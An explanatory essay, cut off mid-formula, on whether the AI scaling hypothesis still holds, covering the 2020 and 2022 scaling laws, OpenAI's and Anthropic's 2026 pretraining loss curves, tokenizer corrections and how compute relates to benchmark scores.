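# Does the AI scaling hypothesis still hold? Compute, benchmark gains, funding and results outsiders cannot check

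## What does the scaling hypothesis claim, and what would count against it?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep getting more capable as developers train them with more computation and more data, using broadly known methods. It mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The idea goes back to early research on neural networks, but few researchers took it seriously before 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and had much the same design. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) read this as a sign that size itself had produced the new skill, and expected larger models to develop more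 such skills.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, observes that the whole industry now builds on that expectation, but warns that scaling in practice is not as simple as making everything bigger. It is hard to judge whether the hypothesis still holds because people use the same name for claims of very different strength, and because much of the newest evidence comes from companies that test their own models and let few others inspect them.

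### How developers build and measure a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token.

Pretraining sets those numbers, which start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes a repeated cycle in which the model assigns a probability to each next token in a piece of real text, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the real text a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens of text and code, the model learns spelling, grammar, facts and much else, because all of these help with prediction.

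Developers then train this base model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, such as a program that passes its tests. Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute, which grows when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or makes several attempts at one problem. For longer jobs, developers also use a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control program around the model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

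Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb gives the total for pretraining:

C ≈ 6ND

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, gives the budget as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

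The rule leaves out RL, and applying it requires values for N and D, which developers of closed models seldom publish. A closed model is one whose parameters (also called weights) the developer does not release, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if at all.

Researchers commonly measure the results of training in two ways. One is pretraining loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token in text held back from training. If a model reading "I really like chocolate" (Raschka's example) gives the three tokens after "I" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (2.30 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 3, or about 1.46. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

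A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For years, researchers used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25% and human experts average about 90%. Much of the dispute about scaling is about how closely success on such tasks is related to loss, which measures prediction.

### The power law of 2020 and the correction of 2022

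Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a large number of small models. The sizes ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When neither model size nor data held a run back, the loss L followed a power law in compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the researchers split it into tokens. The relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. The result also held beyond the web pages in the training data, since the loss on books and on Wikipedia fell in parallel.

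Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their fits that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion. All three were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

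Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss for each budget. With all three methods, they concluded that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go to a model roughly three times larger, trained on roughly three times as many tokens.

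"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Developers lower the rate as a run goes on, following a schedule planned for the run's length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and took loss readings along the way, before the rate had come down. Those readings were too high, which made training on fewer tokens look worse than it was. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, and the curve bends slightly at larger sizes.

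Chinchilla was trained to test whether a smaller model given more data would outperform a larger one trained with the same compute. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because extra parameters and extra data reduce the loss at almost the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that model size and data should grow together, although the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the rule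 suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run for its users.

None of this overturned the finding that loss falls smoothly with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the advice about how to spend a budget. They also changed the formula, adding a floor that no amount of compute can get below:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E stands for the part of text that is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Kaplan and colleagues had left out a term like E, though they wrote that their line must eventually flatten because text is partly unpredictable.

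### What the arithmetic implies

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

The floor changes the picture further out. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* compares the two formulas, with a floor of 1.69 for the Chinchilla version and an exponent of about 0.15 for the part of the loss above it. Starting both from an arbitrary loss of 3.00 gives these values:

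| Compute | Pure power law (exponent 0.05) | Floor of 1.69 (exponent 0.15 above it) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 2.62 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 2.15 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 1.85 |

The two columns are nearly indistinguishable over the first thousandfold increase in compute. After a millionfold increase they differ widely, and with the floor the loss never halves. Data from a few orders of magnitude therefore cannot show how the curve behaves at much larger scales.

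Both columns also show that returns can get worse even when a law holds exactly. In the pure power law, going from 1× to 10× takes nine extra units of compute and lowers the loss by 0.33. The next step takes ninety and lowers it by 0.29. If the price of a FLOP stays the same, a dollar spent on the second step lowers the loss by about one-eleventh as much as a dollar spent on the first.

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from this. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, the philosopher Toby Ord takes the scaling laws as bad news, because such poor returns imply that progress will soon hit a wall unless something else speeds it up. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, stresses that the laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns, and that the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers turn resources into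 useful computation. Neither disputes the curve, but it doesn't show how valuable a given drop in loss is, and that question remains open.

### Three claims under one name

Some people use "scaling hypothesis" to mean only that loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow. Others mean that lower loss also brings broader ability. The boldest version holds that scaling known methods is enough to reach human-level AI. The everyday version, that more compute and data keep producing more capable systems, depends mostly on whether lower loss keeps bringing broader ability. It could still be true even if human-level AI needed a new invention.

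#### Loss falls predictably with scale

Kaplan and colleagues made this claim, and it has the best evidence. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), Hestness and colleagues had already reported similar regularities across several kinds of task in 2017, and later work extended the law from text to images, video and mathematics. The same paper says the reason for the power law is unclear. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, and added that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Extrapolation therefore relies on how well the laws have fit past results.

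It would count against the scaling hypothesis if a developer trained a large model with enough data and well-chosen settings, and its loss was clearly above what a curve fitted to much smaller runs had predicted. Other developers would have to find the same, since a single disappointing run could be the result of poor settings. The whole field drew wrong conclusions for two years because of a badly chosen learning-rate schedule. The prediction also has to be recorded before the large model is trained, because the floor E is a fitted number, and anyone who fits the curve afterwards can raise E to make a slowdown fit.

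Such a test needs compute on the horizontal axis, which recent public data do not provide. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its base models' losses by date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the losses had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Raschka welcomed the chart and wished for the same plot against training FLOP. A fall over time is good evidence that pretraining is still improving, but it cannot show that the improvement follows a scaling law in compute, because methods and data changed over the same years.

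#### Lower loss brings broader ability

Branwen gives the fullest early argument for this, under the name "pretraining thesis". He traces a model's error through training in bits per character (the same kind of quantity as loss, but with base-2 logarithms). Pure guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become tiny, even for skills that matter. A model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right name beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character. People manage about 0.7 bits. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between a good model and people is mostly reasoning, common sense and knowledge of how other people think, so a model that closed it would have had to learn them.

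Branwen admits finding this argument unconvincing before GPT-3. A sufficiently low loss might well require intelligence, but nothing guaranteed that real training would reach one. The necessary text might not exist, the models might keep collecting surface facts without learning to reason, or the architecture might stop improving while its performance was still poor. GPT-3's performance changed Branwen's mind, so the case for the claim is empirical and further results could weaken it.

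The loss curve is of little help in predicting a model's abilities. Branwen extrapolated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower its loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues likewise left it to later work to determine whether lower loss improves performance on language tasks that people care about.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers.

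The strongest evidence against the scaling hypothesis would be a loss that keeps falling over several generations of models while scores stay flat on tests that no model could have seen in training. Chinchilla's results did not show this pattern. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic, so the average hid some unevenness in the subjects where one would most like to see reasoning improve.

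It would be a milder problem for the claim if models with the same loss differed in ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked for this in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, then used loss and release date to fit the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain came without any change in loss.

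This counts against treating loss as a complete measure of ability. It counts less against the claim that lower loss helps, because loss could still explain the other half of the gain. The sample of nineteen models is also small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

#### Scaling known methods is enough for human-level AI

Branwen called this the "strong scaling hypothesis". It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. Branwen contrasted this with a "weak" version and attributed it to DeepMind. The weak version holds that compute matters a great deal, but researchers still have to find the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module.

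Supporters of the strong version often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. But the essay does not mention language models or claim that the methods of 2019 were sufficient. A new learning algorithm that made far better use of computation would fit Sutton's lesson but count against the strong scaling hypothesis.

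The strong version is the hardest to refute because it names no scale at which human-level AI should arrive, so its defenders can answer any failure by saying that the models are still too small. A fair test would need a kind of work that competent people do routinely, but on which models fail to improve through several large increases in compute. A new method would then have to succeed at that work without a comparable increase. This second condition matters most because it distinguishes a missing idea from insufficient scale.

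Even then people could argue about which methods were "known". In 2020 Branwen wondered whether developers would soon be discussing a model a hundred times larger, trained on several media, as the core of an agent that learns thousands of tasks by RL. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes". If RL counts as known because it is much older than GPT-3, today's reasoning models look like a success for scaling. But somebody had to work out how to apply RL to language models so that long reasoning improved results, and a defender of the weak version can fairly count that as one of the missing algorithms.

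## Is pretraining loss still falling?

At the end of 2024, many people in the industry thought that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. Outsiders could not check this because the companies with the leading closed models did not publish their recent models' losses. OpenAI and then Anthropic published theirs in late 2026. Loss is falling at both companies, and much faster than before at OpenAI, though OpenAI's figures also show that the earlier doubts had some basis.

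### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI staff who had tried the company's next large model, code-named Orion, found it a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Some thought Orion was not reliably better at coding. Days later, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest model. Both stories relied on unnamed sources and described how good the models seemed, without giving any loss figures.

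Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2024, told Reuters the same month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said the reason was that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. A year later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Of these remarks, which people often quote as a single claim, only the one to Reuters was about existing results. The conference talk was a forecast about data, and the podcast remarks were a judgement about where the next large gains would come from.

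OpenAI released Orion, then its largest model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's and found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged developers thirty times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, then withdrew the model from its developer service that July. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 scores 137, ten points more than GPT-4o but less than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had already released, which scores 142.5.

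According to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, by the machine-learning company Weights & Biases, OpenAI's researchers judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on company code kept out of the training data, because benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data. On the scale OpenAI later published, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. So the larger run lowered the loss, although nobody outside the company could see this for another 21 months.

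### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The company measured all of them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table shows some of these losses, and its last column converts each loss L into e^−L, the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Year | Loss per token | Average probability of the correct token |
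|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen code as the test text because of the result, since it was already using this kind of test for GPT-4.5, well before the losses began to fall quickly. The choice could otherwise look convenient, because the company's models are strong at programming.

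The curve is nearly flat for most of the period. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Raschka writes that the chart confirms pretraining is not plateauing, a claim that fits 2026 much better than the years when people were arguing about it.

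The reasoning models o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904 and 0.902, so close to GPT-4o's that all three models probably came from the same pretraining run, or very similar ones. When a company builds several products on one base model, any chart of loss by release date will show a plateau, so the flat stretch does not mean that OpenAI kept trying to lower the loss and failed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, and in that analysis Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Depending on the fit, the estimated speed-up ranges from about 4 to 10 times. It is much more certain that the decline sped up than by how much, because there are only 13 models, some of which probably share a base, and because the first line averages a sharp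 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the long flat stretch that followed. METR left out the unreleased model, which only OpenAI can use and whose loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

Pachocki also marked abilities along the loss axis. Some are at about 0.76, roughly where GPT-6.2 Astra is, and OpenAI expects others to appear at 0.68 to 0.70. From these labels, the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes fluid-flow problem. The labels near 0.76 describe past results, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on this axis. The labels at 0.68 to 0.70 are more interesting because they are predictions that could soon prove wrong. Starting from the internal model's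 0.732, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, reaching that range would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

### Tokens, bytes and the flat stretch

Interpreting the curve requires knowing what OpenAI averaged the loss over, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and developers change tokenizers between models.

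Suppose two models predict a 12,000-byte file of code equally well (a byte is one character in most code). Each gives the whole file a probability whose negative natural logarithm is 3,000. One model's tokenizer cuts the file into tokens of 3 bytes on average, which makes 4,000 tokens and a loss of 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75 per token. The other's tokens average 4 bytes, which makes 3,000 tokens and a loss of 1.00 per token. The second model's loss is a third higher, even though it predicts the file equally well, because each of its tokens covers more text and is therefore harder to guess.

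The remedy is to divide by something that the tokenizer cannot change:

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

Both models then have a loss of 0.25 per byte. (A small inaccuracy remains, because a model can usually produce the same text through several different sequences of tokens, and the calculation counts only one of them.)

This matters for OpenAI's chart because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, with about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o uses o200k, with about 200,000. thezvi reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokens were, say, 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 per GPT-4 token. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05, compared with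 less than 0.01 in the uncorrected figures.

An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden progress during the flat years and, by contrast, made the 2026 break look sharper than it was. But it could hardly have caused the 2026 fall by itself. To get from 0.904 to 0.761 without better prediction, OpenAI would have had to make its tokens 16% shorter, whereas its last known change made them longer.

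### Is the fall specific to code?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and developers have been putting more emphasis on code in training. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has become no better at predicting anything else. If he is right, the chart shows a change in OpenAI's training data, and the average loss over all kinds of text may have fallen much less.

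Ivanov measured loss for the 19 open reasoning models described earlier on three mixtures of text (web pages, code, and miscellaneous material). Each mixture combined three datasets, and Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the main result changed little with the mixture used. Ivanov concludes that the choice of code probably doesn't matter much.

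That is reassuring, but it does not fully address Ord's worry, which is about a change within one company's models over time. The open models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at every kind of text, so size alone could produce much of the correlation. Two of OpenAI's models could differ mainly in how much code they were trained on, and a comparison dominated by size would not show how much their losses on other text differed. Losses on the individual datasets also agreed less well than losses on the mixtures.

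The general problem predates OpenAI's chart. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma because developers usually report loss on a single body of held-out text and assume the result carries over to other text. Paloma measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, such as individual discussion forums and programming languages. OpenAI could largely settle Ord's objection by publishing the same 13 models' losses on a few other kinds of text.

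OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small, which matters more for small differences in loss than for large ones. If, for illustration, the set had 10,000 tokens and the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.02. That would make the difference between 0.904 and 0.902 meaningless, but a fall to 0.761 would still be about seven times the standard error. The errors would also partly cancel out in a comparison between two models, because every model reads the same text. A small set is more worrying if its contents are unusual, for example if it contains many files of a type that newer models handle especially well.

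Changes in the training recipe can also affect the loss figures. Jared Kaplan and colleagues went wrong in 2020 because they measured losses before the learning rate had come down. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says the way the learning rate is handled at the end of a run is one reason a base model's loss can look worse without the finished product suffering. If OpenAI changed its practice between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, part of the curve would reflect that. But the change would have to be large and well timed to imitate a fall that continues across several models in 2026.

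### Anthropic's curve

The best check on OpenAI's losses is data from another company. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in response to OpenAI's, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). They begin at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later, and Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had 0.279, which is another sign that several products were built on one base model. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, has 0.237. The chart ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026, at 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

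Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 cannot be compared directly, because they were measured on different text and in different units. OpenAI used its own private codebase, which Anthropic cannot have used, and the two companies have different tokenizers. The difference in units alone could explain the gap. If OpenAI's tokens averaged 3.2 bytes, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would be 0.238 per byte, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but this would not show that the models predict equally well, since the texts would still differ. Percentage falls in loss are not directly comparable either, because each kind of text has its own minimum achievable loss, and a 5% fall is harder to achieve near that minimum than far above it.

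What one can compare is whether each series bends. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The published values give a more complicated picture:

| Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.013 | 0.022 |
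| Claude Mythos Preview to the November internal model | 0.025 | 0.043 |

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, so the loss of its released models fell in 2026 at about the same pace as in earlier years. (机器之心 puts the launch in September, which would make the fall 0.031 a year, faster than in either earlier period but still far short of OpenAI's sevenfold jump.) The curve steepens most clearly at the internal models, but Anthropic's chart includes such models only for 2026. A developer always has unreleased models that are ahead of its products, so adding them only at the end would make the curve look steeper there even if nothing had sped up. The August internal model, for instance, already had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. Loss also fell rapidly across the three internal models, by 0.013 in three months, but that is very little evidence for a trend,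 and the later models may simply be bigger.

Anthropic's data therefore confirm that pretraining is still improving. They give only weak support to the idea that it has sped up everywhere.

### A backlog or a faster pace?

If most of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is real, it could have two quite different causes. thezvi takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably continue to accelerate. gw's more mundane explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once.

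gw's argument goes through the dates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is close to METR's break in February. About five or six months seem to lie between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates of the largest training runs are usually three to four months, so there was time for further runs. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then used computing capacity that it had built up in the meantime for a few successively larger runs. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

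The losses offer some support for this. By thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5, released in 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from February 2025. So the first part of the fall only brought OpenAI's main line of models back to a loss the company had already reached with GPT-4.5, a large model it found too expensive to keep offering. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15 in 44 months, or roughly 0.04 a year. That is faster than METR's first line but only about a quarter as fast as its second. If OpenAI had released its improvements as they came, the chart might have shown a fairly steady decline with no break.

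If the backlog explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow to perhaps 0.04 a year once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements and spare computing capacity. If the pace of research has risen, for example because AI systems now do much of the work, loss should keep falling at around 0.156 a year until it nears the floor. The internal model's loss of 0.732 shows that the fall had not stopped by November 2026, but this fits either explanation, because gw's account allows for several larger runs in a row.

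For now the backlog seems the better explanation for most of the break. It accounts for the break's date and the flat years before it. It also accounts for the lack of a comparably sharp bend among Anthropic's released models, where a general speed-up in research should have produced one. It would also help explain why METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, since later training kept improving OpenAI's products while the base models did not improve. METR has since suggested another possible reason for that mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The main evidence for a real acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal models. If their successors keep improving at the pace of autumn 2026, that case will be much stronger.

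Either way, Sutskever's 2024 remark was half right. Pretraining results at OpenAI had flattened and stayed flat for another year, but the plateau was temporary. The later results also count against the simplest version of the data argument, which held that pretraining would stall once developers ran out of fresh internet text. They don't show that internet text was enough, because developers also train on synthetic data, which models generate, and neither company's curve separates the effect of new data from that of better methods or more compute.

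### The missing axis

That last gap matters most for the scaling hypothesis, because both companies plot loss against dates and leave out the compute.

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws give only a very rough estimate of the compute needed for a given fall in loss. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about thirty times the compute, provided that nothing else changed. With a floor of 0.4, chosen here only as an example, and an exponent of 0.15 for the loss above it, it would take nine times. The chart would look the same whether OpenAI used thirty times the compute with its old methods or the same compute with far better ones. Only the first case would be good evidence that the scaling laws still hold.

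Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many of them with far less. That ceiling is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022, so it still allows for a great deal of scaling since then. But McCandlish was arguing that people tend to overestimate the compute, and Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. The size of a single run is therefore a poor guide to how good the model will be, though Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

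GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test, because one of its main differences from GPT-4 was its size. If Karpathy is right that it used ten times the compute, the 2020 exponent predicts that its loss should have dropped from about 0.91 to 0.81. Its actual loss was 0.876, about what the exponent predicts for twice the compute. This fits reports that the run was disappointing, but two things make the comparison uncertain. Researchers fitted the exponent to web text, and code may follow a different one. The tokenizer may also have changed between the two models. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4.5's loss would be 0.834 in GPT-4's units, which is much closer to the prediction.

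OpenAI has published the right kind of test once before, in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report plotted loss on held-out code from the company's codebase against training compute. OpenAI fitted a curve, including a minimum loss that more compute would not reduce, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, and the result matched the prediction. The 2026 chart shows dates instead of compute for later models, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra also matched its predicted curve.

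## Does more training compute bring higher benchmark scores?

Models trained with more compute usually score higher. When researchers hold the training recipe fixed, they can predict the scores of somewhat larger models to within a few percentage points. Compute predicts scores much less accurately when the models come from different companies or years. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, while the main indices of AI ability stayed on their earlier trends.

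### Why a smooth fall in loss can look like a jump

Loss is an average over single tokens, but most benchmarks give credit only for a complete correct answer. If an answer takes ten tokens and a model gives each correct token the same probability p, its chance of producing the whole answer is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the score from 0.1% to 3%, while a smaller step, from 0.8 to 0.95, increases it from 11% to 60%.

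Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options, and the maximum is 100%, or less if some of the official answers are wrong. Between these limits, the shape of the curve of score against compute depends on the mix of questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark score adds up the separate progress on each question, and that models start to get easy questions right long before hard ones.

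The result is often an S-shaped curve. A common formula for it, with C for training compute, is:

accuracy = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)), where z = log₁₀ C

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, β sets the steepness, and a sets where along the compute axis the rise happens. Take a four-option test with a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.95 (so L = 0.70), β = 2 and a = −48:

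| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 26% | |
| 10²³ | 33% | 7 points |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | 27 points |
| 10²⁵ | 87% | 27 points |
| 10²⁶ | 94% | 7 points |

The scores follow a smooth curve that rises little at either end. Someone who tested only two models would think that compute hardly helps if they were the smallest two, or that scaling had run out if they were the largest two.

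Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps can be artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-token example, where p improved gradually. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some jumps are real and occur when a model's loss falls below a threshold. Both could be right about different tasks. Either way, it is hard to forecast from test scores alone, because a model that scores at chance gives little hint of when a larger one will succeed. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs less than five points above chance from their fits because the scores were too noisy.

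### Studies with compute on the axis

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, recorded the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic left off their loss charts, and trained all the models themselves with one recipe. They made 130 training runs on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, accuracy followed a simple law:

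−ln Q = A / C^α

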